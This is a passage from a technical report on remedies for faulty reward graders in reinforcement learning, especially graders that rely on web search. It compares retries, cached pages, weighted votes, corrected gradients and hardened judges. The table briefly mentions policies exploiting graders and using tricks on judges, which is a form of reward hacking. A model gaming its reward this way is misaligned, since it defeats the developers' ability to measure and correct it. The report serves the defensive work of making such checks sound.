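Most of these methods fail on the outdated article about the mayor. A retry returns the same article, and a saved copy preserves it. A second model that reads it will give the same answer as the first, weighted votes will favour the old name, and a corrected gradient will push the trained model harder towards it. Only another source or a newer page can fix the reward. If a search engine instead drops one call in fifty, a retry adds very little work and recovers almost all the dropped calls.

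| Remedy | Suitable for | Not suitable for | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry, then no verdict | Outages, overloaded machines | Wrong results that look normal | Indirect, from truncated answers |
| Saved pages | Results that vary between rollouts | Facts that change | Used for Binary RAR, without a live comparison |
| Second check on rejections | Right answers in unusual forms | Wrong answers that the rules accept | Mathematics |
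| Weighted votes | Scattered errors of a weak verifier | Errors that most rollouts share | Mathematics and logic puzzles |
| Corrected gradient | Random errors at a known rate | Wrong labels, exploits | Mathematics and code |
| Repaired labels, tests or pages | Errors tied to a prompt | Errors that the audit missed | Wrong labels and database queries |
| Hardened judge | Known tricks | New tricks | Judges without tools |

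A real grader has several of these errors at once, so it makes sense to combine remedies, but the order matters. Timeouts scored as zero inflate the measured false-negative rate, so a developer should remove them before estimating the error rates used in a correction. Gupta and Joshi found no method that had been shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

Almost no one has tested these corrections on graders that search the web. The second checkers, weighted votes and corrected gradients described here were all applied to answers that a program could compare or compute, or to the scores of reward models without tools. Even the error rates that a correction needs would be hard to obtain for a search-based grader, because someone would have to establish whether each claim is true independently of the pages the grader reads.
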